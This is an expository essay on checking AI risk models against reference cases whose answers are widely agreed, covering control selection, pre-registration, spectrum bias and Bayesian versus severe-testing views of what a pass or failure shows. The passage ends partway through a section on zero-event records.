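# Sanity-Checking AI Risk Models Against Reference Cases with Agreed Answers

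## What it means to check a risk model on a known case

An AI risk model is any explicit procedure that estimates risk from facts about an AI system or the world around it. Developers, regulators and researchers use risk models to judge dangers that mostly have not yet occurred, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that has not happened, so a common substitute is to run the model on a case whose answer almost everyone already accepts and see whether it gives that answer.

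Suppose an analyst estimates the risk of AI catastrophe by scoring a system on four traits: how many people it reaches, how much it does without human approval, how poorly its developers understand it, and how capable it is. The analyst adds up the points and uses a table to convert the total into a probability. The scheme is meant for the most capable new AI models, but the analyst first tries it on a large email provider's spam filter. The filter reaches a billion people, hides messages without human approval, and runs on a neural network that nobody fully understands. It gets the maximum score on three of the four traits, and the scheme gives it a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over its working life.

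Everyone can see that 5% is too high. If each of a hundred such filters independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be above 99%. It is harder to tell what went wrong. Perhaps the analyst should have multiplied the trait scores instead of adding them, since a system that can do almost nothing dangerous stays harmless however many people it reaches. The table may also turn low scores into probabilities that are far too high, or the scheme may give reach too much weight. Any of these could explain the 5%. Still, the analyst now has a reason to distrust the scheme's figure for a powerful new AI model, which might have looked reasonable on its own.

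The spam filter is the reference case here, and "practically no chance" is the agreed answer. The powerful new AI model is the target case, the disputed one the analyst built the scheme to assess.

### Three kinds of risk model

A probabilistic risk framework covers many possible harms at once and combines their likelihood and severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds on a method that engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. An assessor lists ways an AI system could lead to harm and assigns each a likelihood band and a severity band, and a workbook combines the entries into a report card. The bands are coarse, on the scale of orders of magnitude, because data on novel or rare events are too sparse to support exact probabilities.

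A capability forecast estimates what AI models will be able to do, and when. In January 2026, the best AI model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a human expert about five hours. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast that month for the end of the year was 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Other forecasts concern events with no precedent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress down. They mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

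A threat model traces a path from a source of danger to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses the term for paths that usually include an adversary who intends the harm, such as a criminal group or a terrorist. Threat models can be purely verbal, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) puts numbers on four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and the damage per success. As an invented example, if 100 groups each tried 20 times a year, succeeded 5% of the time and did $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. If an AI model doubled the success rate and changed nothing else, the expected damage would rise to $200 million a year.

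These kinds of risk model overlap. A threat model with numbers can supply one part of a probabilistic framework, and both may depend on a forecast of what next year's AI models will be able to do.

### Why outcomes seldom settle the matter

The standard way to check a risk model's accuracy is to compare its predictions with what happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why this mostly fails for AI. An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records. No such record exists for catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that the risk model is valid without observing the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

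Even in cybersecurity, one of the better-documented fields, the data are limited. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources, and that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically omit any part that AI played. To measure what AI adds to an attack, an analyst also needs attacks carried out without it for comparison, and those are becoming harder to identify as AI becomes part of ordinary operations.

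Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the list of events that need probabilities is incomplete for the most advanced AI, because many possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined. By contrast, a regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and mainly needs to learn how often the drug causes it. Known cases cannot fill the gaps in the list for AI, because an analyst can only run a risk model on a kind of harm that somebody has thought of.

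Some estimates can still be checked against outcomes. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, so a risk model that implied several successful attacks a year would already conflict with the record. Short-range capability forecasts can also be checked. Seven weeks after Cotra made hers, a newer AI model had a measured task length of about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative with ten months of the year still left. But the measurement was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test contained few tasks that long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

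When outcome data are missing, modellers can still check how a model behaves internally. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking how far the result moves when an input changes and whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays stable. They also propose testing single components by experiment. These checks are useful, but the invented scoring scheme could pass the first two. Its output might barely move when the analyst varies a weight, and its ranking of the four traits might never change, but the spam filter would still come out at 5%. Exposing the error takes a fact from outside the scheme, and new frameworks are often published without one. For example, *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate AI risk continually after deployment, uses only illustrative numbers in its worked example.

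### What a failure shows, and what a pass does not

The check assumes that a sound risk model will get the agreed case right, so a wrong answer means that something in the model is unsound. A right answer does not prove that the model is sound, because an unsound model can also give a correct answer.

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) sets out this logic for computer models of groundwater, climate and nuclear waste sites. In its example, a scientist says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A colleague who finds her at home the next day cannot conclude that it is raining. She may have stayed in despite good weather because the paper mattered. Logicians call the mistake "affirming the consequent".

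A numerical model can match a known case and still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors within one model can cancel each other out. This is tempting to overlook, since getting any match at all can take a great deal of work. For example, a scheme that assigns 0% risk to every AI system ever built gets the spam filter right. Oreskes and colleagues also warn that an input error too small to disturb the fit over the period with data can grow large when the modeller projects far beyond that period. Similarly, a risk model that is right about a spam filter may be badly wrong about an AI model that can carry out research on its own, because the two systems are so different.

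A failure is stronger evidence, but the analyst can't tell from it alone where the fault lies. In another version of the story, it rains, but the colleague finds the house empty because the scientist's mother has died. The scientist had described her plans honestly but incompletely. Similarly, the analyst may have designed the scheme only for general-purpose AI models and forgotten to write that down. Or the analyst may have entered the wrong facts about the spam filter. Either fault is easier to fix than a wrong structure. The agreed answer could also be wrong, though that is unlikely in this example.

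Rykiel (1996) surveyed ecological modelling and found that authors disagreed about whether models can be validated or only invalidated, and about whether validation is essential or impossible. Oreskes and colleagues are sceptical, but they accept that matches confirm a model by degrees, and that a flaw becomes less probable as the matches become more numerous and varied. That makes the check worth running, though passing one easy case may add very little support.

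### Where the agreed answer comes from

People can accept the answer to a reference case because somebody observed it, because somebody built it into the case, or because they share a judgement about it.

Flood records and the absence of recent biological attacks are both observed answers. The great advantage of observed answers is that they don't depend on anyone's theory of AI risk, but the record may be patchy, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. A risk model isn't wrong just because it gave a 5% chance to something that didn't happen, so the spam filter example needs the long record of many filters, not just one.

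A built-in answer follows from the way the case is set up. If the analyst sets the number of attack attempts in a threat model to zero, the expected damage has to be zero, and any other result means there is an error in the arithmetic or the code. Earth scientists similarly run computer models on simplified problems that have exact mathematical solutions. Oreskes and colleagues call this a critical step in writing the code, but add that matching the exact solution establishes nothing about the real world. Built-in answers are the most certain kind, but the cases that have them are often the least similar to the target case.

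When nobody can observe or construct the correct answer, modellers have to check against shared judgement instead. For example, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) checks whether its results for familiar systems such as humans look plausible, because we cannot conclusively observe whether another being is conscious. Such agreement can be very solid, but it can also be a shared bias. The people who supply the agreed answer may also be the people whose intuitions shaped the risk model, in which case the match partly reflects those same intuitions.

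The agreed answers to many reference cases rest on more than one of these grounds. The verdict on the spam filter, for example, rests on its long, uneventful record and on a judgement that sorting email gives a system no way to cause a catastrophe.

### Putting numbers on a pass

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on where they started and on how well the result separates a good risk model from a bad one. The starting point is the prior: the probability that a person gives to a claim before counting the new evidence. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25 (one to four). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives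 the rule that joins them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Similarly, in medical screening, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the share of sick patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of sound scoring schemes would get the spam filter right, and that 60% of unsound ones would too, because the case is easy. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who initially gave the scheme a 50% chance of being sound, or odds of 1, would move to odds of 1.5, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and would lower that person's probability from 50% to 20%.

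| Result on the spam filter | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Failure | 0.25 | 20% | 6% |

The table puts numbers on the asymmetry that Oreskes and colleagues describe in words. A pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a failure divides them by four. The table also separates disagreement about the prior from disagreement about the likelihood ratio. A sceptic who starts at 20% and someone who starts at 50% will end with different probabilities, but if they accept the same likelihood ratio, they disagree only about the prior.

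Calibration is a property of a whole set of probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities. Cotra put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. If she is well calibrated, outcomes should fall inside such ranges about six times in ten. One miss therefore proves little, but a run of misses on the same side would suggest poor calibration (Cotra acknowledges a repeated miss with the "again" in her title). Forecasters of AI capabilities can build up a track record over a few years. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an AI catastrophe this decade will get only one outcome per decade, which is too few to measure calibration.

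Earth scientists such as Oreskes and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean adjusting a model's inputs until its output matches the data. This is better called tuning. A tuned groundwater model reproduces the measured water levels because someone adjusted it to fit them, and the match is no evidence that it will predict next year's levels correctly.

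## Choosing the cases and fixing their answers in advance

The analyst with the four-trait scheme might have tested it on a pocket calculator instead of a spam filter. A calculator scores low on all four traits, so the scheme would have given the right answer and its fault would have stayed hidden. An analyst who picks the cases freely and decides the right answers afterwards can make almost any risk model pass. To prevent this, the analyst should settle five things before running the model: which output to test, which cases to use, whose agreement to rely on, what range of results counts as a pass, and where to record these decisions.

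### Which output to test

Most risk models produce several results, and the check should cover the ones that people will act on. The four-trait scheme, for example, gives each system a total score, a probability and a place in a ranking. The ranking could be perfect even if every probability were ten times too high, so a correct ranking would not reassure a regulator who needs the probabilities.

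"Construct validity" is psychologists' term for whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), AI evaluators have given it little attention. One part of it is content validity, which is whether a test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure. For example, an analyst might check a cyber threat model's figure for the number of attacks, because public records include attack counts, but never check its figure for the damage per attack. The model's estimate of total damage depends equally on both figures.

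Separating the inputs from the rule that combines them also helps. *Position* (2025) draws this distinction for evaluations of generative AI. The analyst can ask a colleague to independently score the spam filter on the four traits. If the colleague's scores match the analyst's, the 5% probably comes from adding them or from the conversion table.

### Why harmless and dangerous cases belong together

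A negative control is a reference case where the danger is known to be absent, like the spam filter, and a positive control is one where it is known to be present. An analyst needs both because a risk model can pass every negative control by always outputting "low risk", or every positive control by always outputting "high risk".

As a positive control, the analyst could describe an imaginary program that launches nuclear missiles without human approval and often mistakes flocks of birds for incoming warheads. Nobody would call it safe. But the program is short, its developers understand it completely, only a small crew uses it, and it can only launch missiles. It gets the maximum score on one trait and almost nothing on the other three, so the scheme rates it as less risky than the spam filter. Multiplying the trait scores instead of adding them correctly brings the spam filter close to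 zero, but it does the same to the missile program. The scheme has no trait for what a system controls, and the analyst would not have found this gap by testing only harmless cases.

Psychologists call a similar check "known-groups" validation. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church. Its designers, Thurstone and Chave, showed that church members scored differently from people who didn't go to church. Identical scores would have been a serious problem for the questionnaire.

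Cronbach and Meehl expect only a rough match, because some churchgoers dislike the church and some people who stay at home like it. A match that is too close is also suspicious. In their example, if a question on a children's intelligence test correlated 0.95 with age, it would measure little besides age. Similarly, if a risk model's scores for AI models almost exactly followed the computing power used to train them, the analyst should ask whether the risk model measures anything else.

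Epidemiologists choose negative controls on which their method could plausibly go wrong. Schuemie's *Method Validity* describes a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The researchers also tested a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy, which they did not believe cause the disease. Two of the three showed a statistically significant association with it, which suggests that the study was biased. Schuemie advises against controls such as the last digit of a social security number, which is practically random and so unlikely to reveal bias. The pocket calculator is a poor control for an AI risk model because it, too, is unlikely to reveal bias. The spam filter is a good one because it is harmless but scores high on three traits.

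Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must be subject to the same biases as the real question. A reference case for a risk model should therefore lack the danger but share the features of the target case most likely to distort the estimate.

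Schuemie objects that nobody can know whether two questions share the same biases. His research network, OHDSI, typically uses 50 to 100 negative controls and assumes that such a large set will include the relevant biases. AI risk analysts will seldom find fifty harmless systems that differ in useful ways. Schuemie warns against counting both "ingrown nail" and "ingrown nail of foot", and the spam filters of two email providers are likewise nearly the same case. Analysts will therefore usually have to argue that each case is similar to the system they are assessing, as Lipsitch and colleagues require.

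Researchers often skip that argument. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which only 4.3% of the papers explained why the biases should be the same. The argument can also be wrong. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that bias in the control does not prove bias in the main result, and that a clean control does not rule it out.

Good positive controls are harder to find. Schuemie gives three reasons: few exist for any particular question, the size of the true effect is often uncertain, and doctors who know about a danger take steps to prevent it. The last reason probably applies to AI too, because developers may restrict or withdraw a system once they know it is dangerous, leaving little harm on record.

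OHDSI therefore makes its own positive controls. Its researchers take a drug and a condition it doesn't cause, such as a blood-pressure drug and ingrown nails, and add simulated cases among the drug's users until the number of cases has doubled. This doubles the true risk by construction. Cases added at random would lack the biases of real data and make the control too easy, so the researchers use a statistical model to make the simulated patients resemble the real ones. AI developers do something similar when they plant flaws in AI models.

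### Who agrees, and on what grounds

People usually call a system harmless because nobody has found it doing harm, but that evidence is only as good as the search for harm. Schuemie notes that a lack of evidence about a completely new drug probably means that people don't know enough about it. Likewise, an AI model released last month can't be a negative control just because nobody has reported a problem, whereas a spam filter with twenty years of use can be.

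Lists of agreed answers contain mistakes even in well-studied fields. The 2013 reference set of the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, a drug-safety research project, listed 233 pairs of drugs and medical events as negative controls. A later search of the medical literature found that 40 of them (17%) were wrong or doubtful.

Expert judgement can rest on very little evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine researchers who compare a test of "compulsive rigidity" with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one patient as rigid because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, but describes him as easy-going when asked. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to think this is better evidence than the test. If a risk model disagrees with a panel of experts, the analyst similarly needs to know what the experts looked at before deciding which to doubt.

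The experts should also answer separately, before they see the risk model's result. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease, found that many studies had used blood test results to decide who had the disease. Those studies were partly comparing the tests with themselves. The designer of a risk model should stay off the panel for the same reason.

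### What counts as a pass, and where to write it down

"Practically no chance" is too vague to be a pass mark, but the analyst can derive a number from the track record. Suppose that 1,000 spam filters have each completed a working life without causing a catastrophe. If each had an independent probability p of causing one, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5% for any p above about 0.3%. The analyst could therefore fail any estimate higher than 0.3%. The limit could be much lower if the panel agrees that a filter has no way to cause a catastrophe by sorting email. It might have to be higher if many of the filters share a design, because they would then count as fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

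The analyst should also limit how vague a passing result can be. Bots and colleagues warn that a negative control can appear to show no bias only because the estimate is imprecise. A scheme that gives "between 0% and 40%" for every system would often include the right answer but be useless. It is better to require the whole range to fall inside the pass limits.

The analyst has to make these decisions first because a bad result is easy to explain away. For example, the analyst could get the scheme to give the agreed answer on the missile program by counting everyone within range as people the program "reaches". That definition might be sensible, but adopting it after seeing the result changes the scheme, and the original scheme has still failed.

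A drug-safety paper shows how hard it is to judge such changes afterwards. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* examines side-effect reports for four prostate cancer drugs. Its authors first chose twelve common events, such as nausea and hot flushes, as negative controls, which should show no link to the drugs. For three of the four drugs, the controls were linked to the drug on average. The authors then noticed that five of the twelve were known effects of these drugs or of the hormone changes they cause. They made a new list of eighteen events under a stricter rule, and none of the original twelve were on it. The correction was reasonable, and the authors disclosed that they had not planned it. However, the unexpected link prompted them to check the list, and they might never have done so if the flawed controls had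 shown no link.

Bots and colleagues recommend writing the choices into the study protocol. For a risk model, this could be a dated public document that lists the output, the cases, the reasons each case resembles the target, the panel's members and answers, and the pass range. The analyst should also record which excuses for a failure they would accept. They should then publish every run, because otherwise readers couldn't tell one pass in ten attempts from a pass on the only attempt.

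### Why easy cases overstate accuracy

The main weakness of uncontroversial cases remains even with careful planning. People agree about them because they are clear-cut, and a risk model is most likely to be right about clear-cut cases.

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in medical testing in 1978. A test may separate very ill patients from healthy people almost perfectly but work poorly on patients with mild or ambiguous symptoms. They argued that choosing a broader range of patients and diagnosing them independently might have prevented the early optimism about two tests, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein associated with some cancers. Later writers called the problem "spectrum bias".

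Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Most of the women there are obviously pregnant or are friends and relatives who very likely are not. The test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

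*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which designs that recruited patients and controls separately overstated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among sick people divided by the odds among healthy people. A threefold overstatement would make a test that correctly classifies 80% of each group appear to classify about 87% of each correctly.

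A later analysis of 487 test evaluations estimated a 4.9-fold overstatement for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But only five studies had that design, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the true effect could be very large or absent. The effect also varies between tests. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* excluded studies with separate control groups and found no material change in accuracy, although only five studies remained. Those assays detect the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium, which is either present or absent, so there may be fewer borderline cases.

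AI risk comes in degrees, so it is more like blood pressure than an infection. In an invented example, every system has a true danger between 0 and 10, and systems above 5 should trigger an alarm. The risk model's score equals the true danger plus a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The model raises the alarm if the score is above 5.

For a system at 0, a false alarm requires an error of more than 5 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, so the model is right about 99.4% of the time. For a system at 4, an error of just over 1 point is enough, and the model is right only 69% of the time. By symmetry, the figures for a system at 10 match those at 0, and the figures for a system at 6 match those at 4. The last column of the table shows a faulty version of the model whose scores are 2 points too high on average.

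| True danger | Right answer | Correct, no systematic error | Correct, scores 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No alarm | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| 2 | No alarm | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| 4 | No alarm | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 6 | Alarm | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 8 | Alarm | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 | Alarm | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

Someone who tests the sound version on ten cases at 0 and 10 will see it get all ten right 94% of the time, and might conclude that it is nearly perfect. On ten cases at 4 and 6, it would get about three wrong. Tests at the extremes also rarely reveal the fault in the other version, which passes a single control at 0 about 93% of the time but raises a false alarm for 69% of systems at 4.

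People may disagree about an AI model because the evidence is poor, rather than because the model is close to the threshold. Its true danger could then be anywhere on the scale. The risk model's error is probably larger for such a model than for familiar systems, so the easy cases would still overstate the risk model's accuracy.

Extreme groups can also leave it unclear what a score measures. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale in the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Psychologists derived the scale from hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality", but professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it. The scale passed its original check, but it evidently measures something broader than those patients' condition. A risk model that separates spam filters from missile programs might likewise be measuring how alarming a system sounds.

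### Cases nearer the middle

Adding intermediate cases is the obvious fix, but people agree less about them. In PLOS Medicine's *Progress in Medicine* (2015), the pathologist Andrew Beck highlights a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues on diagnosing breast tissue. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, which is benign tissue with abnormal features. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reports that the study covered 240 cases and 115 pathologists, who mistook atypia for DCIS, a non-invasive form of breast cancer, 17.1% of the time.

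An intermediate case can still be useful if the analyst treats disagreement about it as part of the answer. If half of a panel calls a system dangerous and half does not, neither verdict can fairly serve as the correct answer, but the analyst could still be suspicious of a risk model that assigns 99% probability to either one. This test is weaker than one based on a clear verdict, but it covers intermediate cases, where testing matters.

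People can sometimes agree that system A is riskier than system B without agreeing on how risky either one is. For example, they may not know how dangerous an AI model is, but agree that access to a bank's payment system makes it more dangerous. In the invented example, if the errors for two systems at 4 and 6 are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8, so the scores rank the systems correctly 76% of the time. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a standard medical measure based on the same idea, which is the probability that a test ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one.

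However, ordered pairs don't test whether the scores are too high or too low overall. The faulty version also gets the order right 76% of the time, because adding 2 points to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. An analyst who wants to know whether a system is above the alarm threshold still needs some cases with agreed levels.

Another option is to change a single fact about a case. Cronbach and Meehl describe the equivalent in psychology, where an experimenter changes a person's state and checks whether their test score changes too. If a test is supposed to measure how personally involved someone is in a task, the experimenter can give instructions that increase the involvement and compare the scores.

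Such comparisons can be much more precise, because both versions of the case share most of their error. Suppose one change adds 1 point of true danger. If the two scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the score would rise only 64% of the time. But if most of the error comes from how the scheme treats this particular system, it cancels out when the two scores are compared. If the remaining independent error in each score had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the score would rise 92% of the time.

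The test is more useful if the analyst changes a fact that the four-trait scheme doesn't score. Raising a system's autonomy score automatically raises its total, so that would only check the arithmetic. The analyst could instead disconnect the missile program from the missiles. The program still issues launch orders without human approval, but nothing receives them. Everyone would agree that the danger has almost disappeared, yet all four trait scores stay the same because none of them measures whether the system's orders can take effect.

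Some changes to a case should not affect the risk estimate. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies that gave people a personality test under different instructions, such as "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". If the scores vary widely with the instructions, they are a poor guide to someone's typical behaviour. Similarly, an analyst can rename an AI model or reword its description and check that the estimate stays the same.

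An analyst who uses controlled changes loses agreement about the size of the effect. Most people would accept that requiring human approval makes the missile program safer, but they may disagree about whether it halves the risk or cuts it a hundredfold. For some changes, people can even dispute whether the change raises or lowers risk, as with publishing an AI model's internals, which helps both attackers and defenders.

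### Agreement that is only apparent

A reference case may seem to have an agreed answer only because the analyst asked a single community. A panel of AI safety researchers might be unanimous about a case that software engineers or military planners would dispute. Asking a few people with different training and opposing interests takes little effort. If they disagree, the analyst can still use the case but should report whose answer they used.

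Wording can also hide disagreement. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists who both study "aggressiveness". One means open assault, while the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces one that a test is valid may convince the other that it is not. "Dangerous" is at least as ambiguous, since one panel member may mean that a system could kill someone and another that it could kill millions. The analyst can ask for the probability of a defined harm over a defined period, then ask again in different words. Asking for reasons also helps. Two people may both call the missile program dangerous, one because it acts alone and the other because it misidentifies birds, and they would disagree about which repair makes it safe.

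Other answers are correct at first and then go out of date. A panel that agreed in January 2026 that ten-hour software tasks were too long for any AI model would probably have been wrong by the spring. Even the answer for the spam filter could change. If the email provider replaces the filter with a general-purpose AI model that can read messages and act on them, people may still call it "the spam filter", but the old filter's clean record no longer settles the answer. *Position* points out that a measurement valid in one context may not be valid in another, so people need to re-examine it before each new use.

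People are sometimes right to trust an instrument over the judgement they first used to check it. As Cronbach and Meehl recount, people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Now everyone trusts a thermometer over their own hand, and with good reason. Different observers got the same readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually had a theory that explained why mercury expands. An analyst who dismisses a failed reference case because they consider the risk model more reliable than the agreed answer would need a comparable record for that model, and no model of catastrophic AI risk has one yet.

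Some agreed answers expire, so it helps to date them. *A Time-Indexed Reference Standard of Adverse Drug Reactions* takes its cases from changes that the US Food and Drug Administration made to drug labels in 2013, and contains 62 positive cases and 75 negative controls. Researchers know when each warning appeared, so they can test whether a method would have detected the danger from earlier data. AI risk analysts could attach a date and a system version to every agreed answer, and ask the panel again whenever the system changes.

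## Working out how much a pass or a failure is worth

Once the analyst has fixed the cases and the pass marks, the value of a result depends on how likely a sound risk model is to pass and how likely an unsound one is to pass. A sound model is one that is accurate enough about the target case for the decision that depends on it.

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 risk models like the analyst's are sound, so the prior is 30%. A sound model passes 95% of the time, since it can still fail if, for example, someone enters a wrong fact. The table compares an easy case, which unsound models pass 80% of the time, with a harder one, which they pass 20% of the time.

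| Out of 1,000 risk models | Easy case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass | 285 | 285 |
| Unsound models that pass | 560 | 140 |
| Chance that a model is sound after a pass | 34% | 67% |
| Sound models that fail | 15 | 15 |
| Unsound models that fail | 140 | 560 |
| Chance that a model is sound after a failure | 10% | 3% |

Sound models pass both cases equally often, so the difference in how much a pass is worth comes entirely from how often unsound models pass. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, on the easy case and 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, on the harder one. About nine independent passes on easy cases would provide as much evidence as one pass on the harder case.

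One failure on an easy case outweighs several passes. If we start out 30% confident in a model and it passes four independent easy cases but fails a fifth, our confidence drops to about 18%.

### Estimating how often an unsound model would pass

The analyst can estimate the pass rate of unsound risk models by deliberately adding faults to a model, as programmers do in mutation testing to check their software tests. The analyst could make twenty copies of the four-trait scheme, put a different plausible fault in each, such as a doubled weight or a misprint in the conversion table, and run them all on the reference case. If sixteen copies still pass, 80% is a reasonable estimate of the pass rate for models with those kinds of faults, but it may be badly wrong for faults the analyst didn't think of.

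For the two versions of the invented alarm in the previous section, a pass on a system with a true danger of 0 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, while a pass on a system at 4, close to the alarm threshold, has a ratio of 2.2. If the probability that the alarm is sound starts at 30%, a pass on the first system would raise it to 31%, while a pass on the second would raise it to 49%. The borderline pass is stronger evidence even though the sound version fails that case almost a third of the time. Passing an easy case is therefore weak evidence, even without spectrum bias.

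Doubt about the agreed answer makes both a pass and a failure less informative. In the drug-safety reference set described earlier, 17% of the negative controls turned out to be wrong or doubtful. Suppose the answer to the harder case has a 17% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong answer swaps passes and failures. A pass would then raise the 30% to only 53%, and a failure would lower it to 11% instead of 3%.

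### Five cases, or one case five times

Five independent passes on easy cases multiply the odds that the model is sound by about 2.4, which raises the probability from 30% to about 50%. "Independent" means that for someone who already knows whether the model is sound, one result doesn't help predict the next. Results often aren't independent, because an unsound model carries the same fault from case to case.

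An 80% pass rate among unsound models can arise in two ways. Each unsound model might have an independent 80% chance of passing each case, so that only 33% would pass all five. Alternatively, 80% of unsound models might have faults that none of the five cases can reveal, while the rest have faults that all five reveal. Each model's last four results would then repeat its first. If each sound model also got the same result on every case, the probability would stay at 34% however many such cases the analyst added.

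Near-copies of a case are close to the second situation. Suppose a sound model that passes the first case always passes the other four, and an unsound model that passes the first has a 98% chance of passing each of the others. Five passes then raise the 30% to 36%.

For example, the four-trait scheme would correctly rate a pocket calculator, a kitchen timer, a doorbell, a bathroom scale and a digital thermometer as harmless. All five score low on every trait, so the scheme gets them all right for the same reason. The spam filter and the missile program are more useful, because the filter reveals the fault in adding the scores and the missile program reveals the missing trait. An analyst can plan for this by noting which fault each case would expose and replacing any case that only exposes faults another case already exposes.

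Some faults may affect only the target case, such as a mistake about AI models that can carry out their own research, and even a varied set of reference cases would miss them. Suppose a quarter of the 700 unsound models have only faults of this kind. Even if the analyst had unlimited cases and sound models never failed, 300 sound models and 175 unsound ones would pass every case, so the probability that a passing model is sound could never rise above 63%.

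### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without using priors. She holds that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. The easy case is not a severe test, because it catches only 20% of unsound models, while the harder case catches 80%.

Mayo also takes into account how the analyst got the result. Suppose the analyst tries ten independent cases, each as hard as the harder one, and reports only a pass. An unsound model has an 89% chance of passing at least one of the ten, so the reported pass is not severe. A Bayesian who updates with likelihood ratios, as above, should agree. The evidence is that the model passed at least one of the ten cases, which a sound model would almost certainly do too. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1, which raises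 the probability that the model is sound from 30% to 32%. If the builders would have kept tuning the model until it passed, the ratio is close to 1.

The disagreement is about priors. Mayo distinguishes how well someone has tested a claim from how probable the claim is. A Bayesian can reply that people who have to act need the probability. If only 10 of the 1,000 risk models were sound, about 10 sound models and 198 unsound ones would pass the harder case. The test would be just as severe, but a model that passed would have less than a 5% chance of being sound, so relying on it would be reckless.

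Mayo rejects this kind of argument because the share of sound models in a pool doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone has tested this particular model. The objection has some force here, since nobody knows what share of AI risk models are sound, and an analyst could choose a pool that makes the model look good. A Bayesian can partly answer it by publishing the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply their own priors.

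Mayo's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that "unsound" covers every way a model can be wrong, including ways nobody has imagined, so nobody can say how often unsound models would pass. She prefers to test for one specific error at a time and to conclude only that this error is absent. A Bayesian can do nearly the same by estimating a pass rate for each known fault and setting aside a share for unknown ones, like the quarter in the example above. That share is a guess, but readers can see it and change it.

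### What a clean record can show

Many agreed answers are based on a record with no events. If events occur independently at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to a record of 50 years without an event.

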